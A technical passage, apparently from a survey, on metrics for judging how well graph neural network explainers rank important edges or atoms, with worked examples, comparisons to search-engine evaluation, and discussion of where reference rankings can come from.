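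Some explainers that separate important parts from unimportant ones may also order the important parts well. Label-based scores can't provide evidence of this, because an AUROC of 1 is compatible with every possible order of the important parts.

### Correlating scores with labels

It might seem that a rank correlation would fix this, even with the same labels. It doesn't, and for Kendall's tau the proof takes a few lines. Call a pair concordant if the scores and the labels put it in the same order, and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. Let C and D be the numbers of such pairs. The usual version for data with ties is

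tau-b = (C − D) / √( pairs not tied in the scores × pairs not tied in the labels )

1. If no two scores are equal, all n(n−1)/2 pairs are untied in the scores.
2. Only the mixed pairs are untied in the labels, and there are m(n−m) of them.
3. A mixed pair is concordant if the important part has the higher score. So C = AUROC·m(n−m) and D = (1 − AUROC)·m(n−m), which makes C − D equal to (2·AUROC − 1)·m(n−m).

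Substituting these values gives

tau-b = (2·AUROC − 1) · √( m(n−m) / (n(n−1)/2) )

The square root depends only on the size of the graph and the number of important parts, so on any one graph, tau-b is AUROC on a different scale. In the eight-edge example, tau-b is 0.756 for both P and Q and 0.661 for both R and S.

The new scale is also harder to read. A perfect explainer can't reach 1, because many labels are equal but no two of its scores are. In the 25-node graph with a five-node motif, the highest possible tau-b is 0.58, which a reader used to correlations might mistake for a mediocre result. The maximum differs between graphs, so averaging over a dataset gives some graphs more weight than others. That could change which of two explainers ranks higher for reasons unrelated to the order of the important parts.

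If some scores are equal, tau-b also depends on the number of ties. That number gives some indication of how finely an explainer distinguishes the parts, but not of whether the distinctions are correct.

Spearman's rho has the same limitation. For scores without ties, it works out as

rho = (2·AUROC − 1) · √( 3m(n−m) / (n² − 1) )

This gives 0.873 for P and Q and 0.764 for R and S.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a correlation of this kind in a study of drug molecules, *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization*. They trained GNNs to predict how strongly compounds inhibit six proteins in the tyrosine kinase family. They worked with activity cliffs, pairs of molecules that share most of their structure but differ at least tenfold in potency. Atoms found only in the more potent molecule are labeled +1, those found only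 in the less potent one −1, and those in the shared structure 0.

Shi and colleagues then compute Spearman's rho between the explainer's scores and the labels of the atoms that the two molecules don't share. They describe this as testing whether the size of the scores corresponds to the direction of the labels. Since these atoms have only two possible labels, the formula above applies, and AUROC is now the chance that a random +1 atom scores higher than a random −1 atom. If four atoms are unique to the stronger molecule and three to the weaker one, rho can't exceed 0.87.

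For Grad-CAM, the correlation rose significantly when the researchers trained the GNN with a penalty that encourages it to keep or drop whole regions of a molecule. This is evidence that the scores separated the two groups of atoms better, but not that Grad-CAM identified which added atoms raised the potency most, since they all have the label +1.

The paper takes a positive correlation to mean only that atoms that raise activity tend to score higher than atoms that lower it. Shi and colleagues also call their labels a heuristic benchmark, because a change in one place can affect potency through the shared part of the molecule. The labels may therefore be wrong about which atoms mattered, as well as leaving out how much each one did.

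### The same argument about search engines

Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have had a similar debate about how to label documents. TREC, a long-running series of retrieval experiments, traditionally labelled each document as relevant or irrelevant to a topic, and one sentence on the topic was enough to make a document relevant. In *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) objected that this gives a search engine as much credit for finding a marginally relevant document as for finding a highly relevant one.

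Järvelin and Kekäläinen drew on judgments by six master's students, who had reread documents for 38 TREC topics and graded them on a four-point scale. Of the 2,772 documents that TREC had labelled relevant, the students judged only 13% highly relevant and 26% fairly relevant. They judged 36% marginal, meaning that the document pointed to the topic but added nothing to the topic statement, and 25% irrelevant. The researchers worried that a search engine could be better at finding the best documents and still look no better overall, because other engines found the marginal ones just as well.

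They tested this on five sets of search results, A to E, for 20 of the topics. Their metrics add up the value of the documents in a ranked list and compare the total with that of an ideal list. One version also discounts documents further down the list. The table shows the average discounted scores under three ways of valuing the four grades, from irrelevant to highly relevant.

| Values of the four grades | A | B | C | D | E |
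|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1, 1 (binary) | 0.292 | 0.294 | 0.287 | 0.335 | 0.331 |
| 0, 1, 10, 100 | 0.211 | 0.238 | 0.236 | 0.279 | 0.247 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (only the best count) | 0.192 | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.259 | 0.224 |

With binary values, D led E by only 0.004, and no two systems differed by a statistically significant amount. With values of 0, 1, 10 and 100, D led E by 0.032 and was significantly better than A. Without the discount, both D and E were significantly better than A.

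This is fairly weak support for grading. D and E came first and second under all three schemes, so grading mostly widened the gaps between systems and changed the order of only the bottom three. Twenty topics is a small sample, as Järvelin and Kekäläinen acknowledge, and a second statistical test found no significant differences. They also cite their earlier work, in which the relevance scale affected both the relative performance of retrieval methods and the significance of the differences. Kekäläinen examined the scale's effect on system rankings again in *Binary and graded relevance in IR evaluations* (2005).

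The bottom row of the table, which corresponds to labelling only edge a, also showed no significant differences. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, Voorhees (2001) found that scores based only on the best documents, as in that row, can be unstable because there are few such documents and TREC's assessors often disagreed about which page was best. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's discounted cumulative gain was more stable because it uses all the judgments while still favouring the best documents.

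Grading requires deciding how much more an excellent document is worth than a marginal one, and nobody can say whether it is worth ten times as much or a hundred. Järvelin and Kekäläinen concede that any such number is arbitrary, but argue that treating the two as equal is also arbitrary and fits the evidence on relevance less well. They advise trying several sets of values to see whether the conclusions change.

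That answer applies to graphs too, but the evidence for it doesn't, because it depends on people reading two documents and agreeing that one is more useful. People can't tell by looking at two edges which one a GNN relied on more, so a graded reference for edges has to come from somewhere other than human judgment.

### When the order matters

Järvelin and Kekäläinen base the choice of metric on how people use the results. They suggest scoring only the top of the list for busy users, who look at a few answers, and giving the best documents far more value than the rest. For patient users, who are willing to read through marginal answers, they suggest scoring a longer list and giving the documents more even values. In their view, traditional binary metrics suit only very patient users.

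Some people who use explanations can act on only the few highest-scored atoms or edges. A chemist may have the budget to make two variants of a molecule, each with one atom changed, and will change the two atoms with the highest scores. A fraud analyst with hundreds of alerts may check three transactions for each. If those transactions were the top three edges in the eight-edge example, the analyst would cover 95% of the importance with R and 50% with Q. Both users would have chosen Q if they had relied on a label-based benchmark.

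An analyst who always checked four edges would do better with Q, because those edges would cover 100% of the importance, compared with 95% for R. Labels lead to the right choice here because the analyst checks the whole set, so the order of the edges makes no difference. The same is true when software displays an explanation as a subgraph highlighted in a single colour.

Labels also lose nothing when only one part is important, because there is no other important part to rank it against. The same is true when the important parts contributed equally, as the phenyl rule implies for the ring atoms.

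How useful it is to measure ranking also depends on how well explainers perform on the benchmark. Explainers had so much trouble finding the houses in GraphXAI's basic synthetic dataset that comparing how they rank the edges inside them is not yet useful. But the explainers that scored almost perfectly on the white-box benchmark could still differ widely in how they order the important edges.

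## Metrics that compare two rankings

Scored against labels, Q got a perfect AUROC and R a slightly lower one, although R shows a reader far more of what drove the prediction. A metric that scores order needs a reference ranking. In the eight-edge example, the known contributions rank a first, then b, c and d, with e, f, g and h tied for last because they contributed nothing. Most of the metrics below put R above Q, but they penalize Q by different amounts, and several behave strangely on graphs.

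### Correlation over the whole list

Kendall's tau-b works with a graded reference just as it did with labels. Of the 28 pairs of edges, this reference orders 22 and leaves six tied. P gets all 22 right, Q reverses the six pairs among a, b, c and d, and R reverses only d and e. Dividing the correct pairs minus the reversed ones by √(28 × 22), or 24.82, gives:

P: 22 / 24.82 = 0.886

Q: (16 − 6) / 24.82 = 0.403

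R: (21 − 1) / 24.82 = 0.806

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, with tied parts each given the average of the ranks they occupy. Edges e to h tie for ranks 5 to 8 in the reference, so each gets 6.5. Rho is 0.939 for P, 0.685 for Q and 0.875 for R.

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) uses tau to test whether an individual explanation is stable, because tau is more sensitive to local swaps, and rho for overall trends. The two metrics can differ on which explainer scores better. S, which ranked the edges b c d e a f g h, reverses four pairs and Q reverses six, so S has the higher tau-b, at 0.564. But rho depends on squared distances between ranks, which add up to 28 for S and 25 for Q, so S has the lower rho, at 0.647. The top two edges carry 45% of the importance in S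 and 20% in Q, so in this example comparing only the top edges also puts S ahead, as tau-b does.

That is partly luck, because neither statistic accounts for how much each edge contributed. Swapping a with b, or c with d, reverses one pair, as R does, and tau-b is 0.806 in all three cases.

P ranks every edge correctly but scores below 1 on both correlations because, as with labels, the reference has ties that P breaks. An explainer that gives every edge a different score can reach at most √(22/28), or 0.886, on tau-b here. To reach 1, an explainer would have to give the four irrelevant edges the same score.

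The concordance index avoids this penalty by counting only the pairs that the reference orders. It is the share of those pairs that the explainer orders correctly, with ties in the explainer's scores counting as half. It is 1 for P, 0.727 for Q and 0.955 for R. With a two-level reference it equals AUROC, so it is the natural extension of AUROC to a graded reference.

Papers don't always make clear how they handled ties. Mikriukov and colleagues give a formula for tau that has no tie correction and would give P 0.786 instead of 0.886, but they computed their results with SciPy, whose default is tau-b.

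### Giving more weight to the top

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) descends from the search-engine metric of Järvelin and Kekäläinen. It uses the amounts in the reference as well as the order. In its common form,

DCG = Σ (importance of the part at position i) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG of the explainer's order / DCG of the ideal order

The ideal order of the eight edges has a DCG of 50/1 + 30/1.58 + 15/2 + 5/2.32, or 78.6. Q's order gives 51.0 and R's gives 78.4, so their NDCGs are 0.649 and 0.997. P's NDCG is 1 because the order of edges that contributed nothing doesn't affect the sum. Swapping c with d lowers the score to 0.991 and swapping a with b lowers it to 0.906, so mistakes with the same tau-b can have different NDCGs.

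Q's NDCG of 0.649 is only slightly above the 0.629 that a random order of these eight edges averages, and even the worst possible order gets 0.421. NDCG therefore needs a random baseline beside it, whereas tau and rho average zero for random orders. NDCG also depends on how gain is defined. The values above use linear gain, meaning each edge's gain is its importance. Search engines often use 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, which suits grades from 0 to 3 but would give edge a practically all the gain if the grades were percentages.

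Vigna's weighted tau (2015) also compares pairs but gives some more weight than others. In its usual form, a pair has the weight 1/r + 1/s, where r and s are the two parts' ranks. Reversing a and b therefore has a weight of 1 + 1/2, while reversing d and e has a weight of 1/4 + 1/5. With the ranks taken from the reference, P scores 0.949, Q 0.256 and R 0.899. SciPy's default averages this value with a second one that takes the ranks from the explainer. Weighted tau doesn't need amounts of importance, so it is useful when a reference supports an order but not a statement such as "a mattered ten times as much as d".

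Tau, weighted or not, requires both rankings to contain the same items. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025), which ranks subgraph patterns by how useful they are for classifying graphs, couldn't always meet that condition. It also objected that plain tau treats disagreement at the bottom as seriously as disagreement at the top. It turned to rank-biased overlap (RBO), which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in 2010:

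RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · (number of parts shared by the two top-d lists) / d, summed over depths d = 1, 2, 3, …

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1. *Extracting Backbones in Weighted Modular Complex Networks* (2020) explains that a small p gives more weight to the top of the lists, while a p close to 1 extends the comparison further down. The parameter can be understood as the probability that a reader who starts with the first part continues from each part to the next. Such a reader looks at two parts on average when p = 0.5 and ten when p = 0.9.

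Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed RBO for lists without a fixed end. On a finite graph, the sum must stop at some depth s, so two identical rankings score only 1 − p^s. For the eight edges, it makes sense to stop at depth 4, since the reference has no order below that, and to divide by the maximum, 1 − p^4. With p = 0.5, Q then scores 0.156 and R scores 0.983. With p = 0.9, Q scores 0.369 and R scores 0.947.

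| Metric | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.886 | 0.403 | 0.806 | 0.564 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.939 | 0.685 | 0.875 | 0.647 |
| NDCG, linear gain | 1 | 0.649 | 0.997 | 0.780 |
| Weighted tau | 0.949 | 0.256 | 0.899 | 0.363 |
| RBO to depth 4, p = 0.5 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.983 | 0.272 |
| Feature agreement, k = 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature agreement, k = 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
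| Rank agreement, k = 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

### Agreement at k

The last three rows come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a study of how practitioners compare explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information they use, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Eighteen cared about the order of those features and 19 about their signs, while 16 also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought raw scores from different methods were not comparable.

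Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six metrics. Four of them compare the k parts with the largest scores, ignoring sign when they select the parts:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k parts that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement counts a shared part only if it has the same position in both.
- Sign agreement counts a shared part only if both explanations give it the same sign.
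- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

The other two metrics, Spearman's rho and pairwise rank agreement, apply to any set of parts the user chooses. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Among edges a to d, it is 0 for Q and 1 for R. Agarwal and colleagues later used these metrics in OpenXAI, a benchmark for models of tabular data released in 2022, to compare explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which serve as the reference.

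Feature agreement is the top-k overlap between two rankings. The Jaccard score that Groß and colleagues use is equivalent, because an agreement of F corresponds to a Jaccard score of F / (2 − F). Feature agreement ignores order within the top k, so at k = 4 it scores Q above R, as the labels did. At k = 2 it scores R higher.

Rank agreement does test order, but it counts an edge only if its position matches exactly. If an explainer puts the irrelevant edge e first and then a, b, c and d in the right order, those four edges are each one place too low and rank agreement at k = 4 is 0, the same as for Q. The metric suits someone who cares exactly which part came first and which came second, but it shows little about how far off a ranking is.

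Chance levels also differ between these metrics. If two explanations rank n parts at random, feature agreement averages k/n and rank agreement averages 1/n. Krishna and colleagues compared explainers on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, using k = 5. Random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement, 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, 0.14 on rank agreement and zero on rho. They found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other metrics, a difference that chance alone would produce.

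### What graphs do to these metrics

Most edges of a typical graph contribute very little to a prediction, but their order can largely determine a rank correlation. Suppose a graph has 100 edges, four that matter and 96 with tiny but unequal contributions. The 96 edges form 4,560 of the 4,950 pairs. An explainer that ranks the important four on top in the correct order and shuffles the rest will get a tau of about 0.08. One that ranks the important four on top in reverse order and the rest correctly will get 0.998.

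Treating contributions below some threshold as ties removes the noise, but it lowers the ceiling of tau-b to 0.28 in the same graph, so even a perfect explainer scores poorly. The concordance index has no such ceiling, but 384 of the 390 pairs that the reference still orders match an important edge with an unimportant one. An explainer that reverses the order of the four important edges therefore still scores 0.985. On large graphs, the concordance index is close to AUROC and just as insensitive to the order of the important parts.

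NDCG is more robust because adding irrelevant edges below the important ones doesn't change it, so Q would still get 0.649. Another solution is to report two numbers, AUROC for separating important parts from the rest and a rank correlation over the important parts alone. Leaving out parts that cannot affect the prediction also helps. When Nerini and colleagues compare two explanations of a node's prediction, they use only the edges in that node's computation graph, meaning those from which messages can reach it.

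Some explainers have the opposite problem and produce too few distinct scores. *BetaExplainer* (2024) takes GNNExplainer as the best representative of existing edge explainers partly because its scores can rank edges, whereas a rival method only marks each edge 0 or 1. A rank correlation can still be computed from 0/1 scores, and it can be high. Suppose an explainer gives edges a to d the score 1 and the other four 0. Its tau-b is 0.853 and its rho is 0.930, both higher than R's, although it does not rank any important edge above another. Tau-b's denominator shrinks for every pair the explainer ties, so ties lower the result only a little.

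The concordance index gives this explainer 0.864, below R's 0.955. Its NDCG ranges from 0.649 to 1, depending on how the software breaks the ties, with an average of 0.815. Averaging over random tie-breaks is fairer than relying on the order of edges in a file. Ties can also affect Krishna and colleagues' pairwise rank agreement, which appears to have no rule for them. For each pair, this metric checks whether the first-listed part is more important than the second. If the reference ties edges e through h, P scores 0.786 over all eight edges, but an explainer that ranks these irrelevant edges in the order h, g, f, e scores 1.

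#### Signs and directions

Signed scores can be ranked by signed value or by magnitude. Suppose edge e counts against the prediction with a contribution of −40%, and the other contributions are unchanged. Edge e then ranks last by signed value but second by magnitude, after a. The tau-b between the two orders is 0.52, so a flawless explainer could lose about half its score if it uses one order and the benchmark uses the other. Krishna and colleagues and Mikriukov and colleagues rank by magnitude. Di Mauro and colleagues rank by signed value because they want to start by removing the edges that support the prediction.

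*Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) normalises scores to between 0 and 1 so that methods can be compared. Rescaling a range of −40 to 50 this way would preserve the order of the edges, so rank correlations would not change, but an edge with no contribution would score 0.44. If NDCG used these scores as gains, it would reward an explainer for listing irrelevant edges. A reference with signed scores therefore needs a different treatment for NDCG, such as separate scores for supporting and opposing parts.

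Ranking the two directions of an undirected edge separately also affects the result. If only one direction of each important edge carries useful messages, the eight edges become 16 entries, four important and 12 tied at zero. The highest tau-b that an explainer without tied scores can reach then falls from 0.886 to 0.671, though neither the graph nor the explainer has changed. Adding the scores for the two directions restores the eight entries, but scores with opposite signs may cancel, so an edge that mattered in both directions may end up near the bottom of a ranking by magnitude.

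Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice affects real results. When they ranked directed edges, a ranking built for one way of removing edges scored best if the evaluator removed edges the same way in nine of 11 combinations of dataset and model. When they ranked undirected edges, this held in all 11. Breaking ties at random in 20 different ways changed none of their conclusions.

Averaging top-k overlap over graphs of different sizes can mislead, as it can with tau-b, because the overlap expected by chance depends on graph size. If k is fixed at 4, for example, the top k edges are half of an eight-edge graph but only 4% of a 100-edge one. Krishna and colleagues partly avoid this by also using proportions, such as the top 25% of features. Another option, which works for every metric here, is to subtract each graph's random baseline before averaging.

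### Should explainers agree with each other?

Researchers also use these metrics to compare one explainer with another, without a reference. They disagree about whether the result is evidence of quality, a dispute that began in natural language processing.

Some networks for text compute attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the next step, and people often read these weights as an explanation. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used Kendall's tau to compare attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. The correlation was usually low, and they took this as evidence against reading attention as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

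In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues (2021) applied the same test to the methods that had served as the standard of comparison. According to Krishna and colleagues, Neely and colleagues showed that LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, two variants of SHAP and attention-based explanations disagree with one another, as measured by Kendall's tau. A low correlation between attention and one of these methods therefore doesn't show that attention is at fault. Neely and colleagues concluded that rank correlation between methods does not measure the quality of an explanation.

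Their conclusion about agreement is right, but disagreement still carries some information. If two methods are meant to measure the same thing about the same prediction and rank the parts differently, at least one of them is wrong. But methods often measure different things. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input, while Integrated Gradients divides the total change in output from a blank input among the parts, so both can be computed correctly and still give different rankings.

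Agreement is weaker evidence because methods can share a mistake. Suppose two further explainers copy Q's ranking, so the group has P, R and three explainers with Q's ranking. P's average tau with the other four is 0.66, and Q's is 0.77. A researcher who trusted consensus would choose Q and discard P, even though P was right. Training can also produce agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanations a training objective for the model.

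In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, agreement between explanation methods varied widely. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had 0.001 over single pixels. The researchers suggest that the size of the units may matter, though the two comparisons also involve different methods. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolve such conflicts, and 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or no way of deciding.

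#### Evidence from graph networks

If an explainer's rankings vary between runs on the same graph, they can't be expected to match another explainer's. Di Mauro and colleagues ran GNNExplainer five times on each graph, from different random starting points, and often got weakly correlated rankings. In a pilot, training for up to 1,600 epochs per explanation did not make the rankings stable. Any correlation between GNNExplainer and a second method will therefore include this noise, so a study should also report the correlation between restarts as a benchmark for correlations between methods.

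Nerini and colleagues, by contrast, report generally high stability among widely used explainers, but they measure it differently. They scale each list of edge scores to a vector of length 1, then subtract half the distance between the two vectors from 1. If four edges score 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 in one run and the reverse in the next, their stability is 0.98, even though the ranking is reversed. Rankings can therefore be unstable even when stability by this measure is high. The same is true of cosine similarity, another way to compare two lists of scores, which is 0.999 for these two runs.

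In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured rank agreement between models instead of explainers. They trained 116 GNNs to predict a car's next action from a graph of the traffic scene and kept the 32 that performed nearly as well as the best. For each model, they used SHAP to rank the features of the object that the model treated as most relevant. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.07. This corresponds to an average rho of about 0.04 between pairs of models. For a set of 100 simpler tree-based models, W was 0.32.

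For predictions that identified the right object, the GNNs' W rose to 0.14, but this may not reflect better agreement. Random rankings from m models have an average W of 1/m, so the W expected by chance rises when fewer models identify the right object, reaching 1 for a single model. Spieker and colleagues also used a chance-corrected statistic to measure agreement on which features belong in the top k, and found less agreement for correct predictions than for all predictions. Low agreement doesn't necessarily count against SHAP, because equally accurate networks may rely on different features.

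In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the attention debate to graphs and compared edge scores with the model's behaviour instead of with other explainers. They suppressed the attention on one edge at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. On the Cora citation network, attention averaged over the layers of a two-layer GAT had a Pearson correlation of 0.18 with these drops. When they instead multiplied the attention weights along each path to the target node and added up the products, the correlation was 0.85. The low correlation for averaged attention therefore came from a faulty way of converting attention into scores, which a comparison with other explainers might not have revealed.

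With GATv2, a later attention architecture, the improved scores had a Pearson correlation of just 0.10 on the same task, but they predicted which edges would change the predicted class with an AUROC of 0.96. Pearson correlation tests whether the scores are proportional to the effects, so it can be low even when the scores rank the edges well. A rank correlation doesn't require proportionality, but it gives the many edges with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter.

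### Requirements and blind spots

| Metric | What it needs | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau-b | The same parts in both rankings and a rule for signs | Amounts, and whether a reversed pair is near the top |
| Spearman's rho | The same parts in both rankings and a rule for signs | Amounts, and whether a displaced part is near the top |
| Concordance index | A reference that orders at least some pairs | Amounts, and the order of parts that the reference ties |
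| NDCG | Non-negative amounts, a discount and a random baseline | Negative evidence, and the order of parts with equal importance |
| Weighted tau | The same parts in both rankings and a weight for each rank | Amounts |
| Rank-biased overlap | A value of p and a rule for ties; the lists may contain different parts | Amounts, and most of what lies far down the list |
| Feature agreement at k | A value of k and a random baseline | Order within the top k, and everything below it |
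| Rank agreement at k | A value of k and an order within the top k | How far a misplaced part has moved, and everything below the top k |
| Sign agreement at k | A value of k and signed scores | Order within the top k, and everything below it |
| Signed rank agreement at k | A value of k, signed scores and an order within the top k | How far a misplaced part has moved, and everything below the top k |

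## Where a reference ranking can come from

We can use the metrics for comparing rankings only if we already know the right order. In the eight-edge example, we stipulated that edge a contributed 50% and edge b 30%. A real benchmark has to get such numbers from the rule that generated the data, experiments on a trained GNN, a GNN whose weights the designers chose themselves, or people. These sources can contradict each other, even for a model with only three inputs.

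### Rules that add up

One ready-made set of contributions comes from chemistry. A molecule's logP is the logarithm of the ratio of its concentrations in octanol, an oily liquid, and in water. In 1999, Wildman and Crippen published a model that estimates logP by adding up one number per atom. Each atom's type depends on its element and neighbours, and each type has a fixed contribution, fitted to measured values. According to *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators* (2024), there are 69 types, and the contributions of carbon atoms range from −0.82 to 0.54. The model therefore ranks the atoms of any molecule by how much they raise or lower its estimated logP.

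In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) used these contributions as a graded reference. They scored explainers with AUROC on the benchmark's classification tasks, such as detecting a benzene ring, and with Kendall's tau on the logP task. For the logP task, they used the Delaney dataset of 1,127 molecules, with a random 80% for training and the rest for testing. For each combination of task, architecture and explainer, they tried 195 model configurations and kept the 10% that predicted best. If an explainer scored bonds as well as atoms, they split each bond's score equally between its two atoms.

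Across all the tasks, Integrated Gradients and CAM (Class Activation Map) were the most accurate. CAM multiplies each atom's final vector by the weights of the output layer. But no method did well on the logP task. One reviewer asked, in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, why tau was low for every explainer and every model.

In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) reran part of the benchmark with Pearson correlation in place of tau. With a GCN, CAM had an AUROC of 0.99 on the benzene task but a correlation of only 0.27 with the Crippen contributions. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues describe their models as predicting Crippen's logP. According to Henderson and colleagues, the models had instead learned to predict measured solubility, which correlates with logP but is more complex.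 A GNN that predicts solubility well need not weight atoms as the logP model does, so a perfect explainer could still score badly. Henderson and colleagues suggested training a model on Crippen's logP itself but did not try it.

Rasmussen, Christensen and Jensen (2023), in *Do machines dream of atoms?*, compared atom scores with Crippen contributions to logP. They mostly used random forests, which average many decision trees. The input was a fingerprint, a list of the small fragments in a molecule. To score an atom, they deleted every fragment that included it and recorded the change in predicted logP. They then treated the scores and the Crippen contributions as two vectors, scaled each to length 1, and took their dot product, which they call the overlap. It runs from −1 to 1.

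The average overlap on 5,000 test molecules was 0.54. An unranked baseline, which gives every atom the same score, averaged 0.32. Rasmussen and colleagues also explained a graph network by removing one atom at a time, and the average overlap was 0.47. They describe the agreement with the reference as only slightly better than in the earlier benchmark, so the mismatch between solubility and logP can't have been the whole problem.

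Part of the remaining gap came from the reference. Deleting every fragment that contains an atom removes a whole chunk of the molecule, but the method assigns the entire effect to that one atom. Rasmussen and colleagues built a second reference, which gives each atom the summed contributions of the chunk that disappears with it. The overlap rose from 0.66 to 0.99 for one molecule and from 0.54 to 0.75 on average. But the baseline, a heatmap with no order, also rose from 0.32 to 0.61, so the average lead over it shrank from 0.22 to 0.14.

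The rest of the gap came partly from the model. For one test molecule, the random forest's prediction was off by only 0.01, yet its atom scores had an overlap of −0.33 with the adapted reference. The forest had learned that certain carbon atoms lower logP when three other fragments are present, although Crippen's model has no such interaction. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues had argued that their models were probably too accurate to have learned a different rule. This molecule shows that a model can predict an additive property almost perfectly with a non-additive rule.

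Under an additive rule, an atom's contribution can also differ from the effect of removing that atom. The carbon in methanol has a different Crippen type from a carbon in ethane because it is bonded to an oxygen. Deleting the oxygen would remove the oxygen's contribution and also change the carbon's. The scores from an explainer that correctly measures the effect of deletion will therefore differ from the published contributions.

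Some differences between atoms are also very small. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) discusses a molecule with three nitrogen atoms, two of which contribute −0.3187 each and the third −0.3239. Tau would penalise an explainer as heavily for ranking the third nitrogen above the others as for confusing the most hydrophilic carbon with the most lipophilic one. A benchmark that uses fitted contributions should treat differences of this size as ties.

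Changing what the model learns can bring it closer to the rule. CrippenNet, the network in *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, predicts each atom's type and then adds up the published contributions. Even when it gets a type wrong, we can see how much that atom added to its prediction. Its designers built it to generate molecules, not to test explainers, but a benchmark with this kind of network would have graded atom contributions that the model actually used.

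### Planted motifs of different strengths

Synthetic data can also provide a reference ranking if the generator plants several motifs and makes some more informative than others. Perotti, Bajardi and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Identity-aware Graph Classifiers through the Language of Motifs*, did this to test GraphSHAP, a method that computes Shapley values for whole motifs.

They generated 250 random graphs for each of two classes, all on the same 100 nodes, with 20% of the possible edges present. They then defined six motifs of ten edges each and assigned each motif to a class. In graphs of its own class, a motif's edges were added with a fixed probability; in graphs of the other class, the generator deleted those edges with the same probability. The probabilities were 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.75, so the first motif was a control and the last was the most informative. The reference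 score for a motif in a particular graph is

expected score = I × C × ρ

where I is 1 if the generator added the motif, −1 if it deleted it and 0 if it did neither, C is 1 or −1 depending on the motif's class, and ρ is the probability.

They trained a GNN that reached 79% accuracy and compared GraphSHAP's scores with the expected ones. The better of two versions had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. The average scores of the six motifs, ignoring sign, were 0.0009, 0.0010, 0.0049, 0.0072, 0.0108 and 0.0263, which is the expected order.

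The averages are better evidence than the correlation. If we pool all the graphs and motifs, a method that used only the class each change favoured, and not the probabilities, would have a correlation of about 0.99 with the expected scores. Most of the expected scores are zero, and the rest form a positive and a negative group, so a method can get a high correlation just by sorting motifs into these three groups. GraphSHAP's correlation of 0.81 is therefore little evidence of whether it ranked strong motifs above weak ones.

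Perotti and colleagues also tested GNNExplainer and SubgraphX and concluded that neither could distinguish frequently planted motifs from rare ones. They had to convert each explainer's output into motif scores, by averaging GNNExplainer's edge scores over the ten edges of each motif and measuring how much SubgraphX's subgraph overlapped with each motif. Neither explainer can assign importance to missing edges, and about half of the expected effects come from deletions. The experiment shows that these explainers aren't suited to the task GraphSHAP was built for, but it is weak evidence that they rank edges badly.

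A more basic problem is that a motif's frequency across the dataset isn't the same as its importance in one graph. All ten edges of a motif would appear together by chance in about one graph in ten million (0.2 to the power of 10). A complete motif is therefore almost conclusive evidence of the class, whether the generator plants it 15% or 75% of the time. An ideal classifier would rely on the rare motif just as heavily whenever it appeared, but the reference gives it a fifth of the frequent motif's score. The trained GNN may well have learned the frequent motifs better, but only an experiment on the GNN could establish that.

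### Measuring the effect of each edge

An obvious way to get a reference ranking is to disturb one edge at a time and rank the edges by how much the prediction changes. This works for any trained model and doesn't require a known rule. Shin and colleagues, whose method for turning attention weights into edge scores we described in the previous section, report both a graded and a two-level comparison from the same experiment.

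For each of 100 target nodes, they weakened every edge that could affect the prediction, one at a time. Kendall's tau compares the ranking of edges by score with their ranking by how much the predicted class's probability dropped. AUROC measures how consistently the scores are higher for edges whose weakening changed the predicted class than for the other edges. The table gives both measures for their path-product scores and for averaged attention, on some of their two-layer models.

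| Model and dataset | Path products: tau | Path products: AUROC | Averaged: tau | Averaged: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, Cora | 0.71 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| GAT, Arxiv | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| GATv2, Cora | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.06 | 0.62 |
| GATv2, PubMed | −0.03 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
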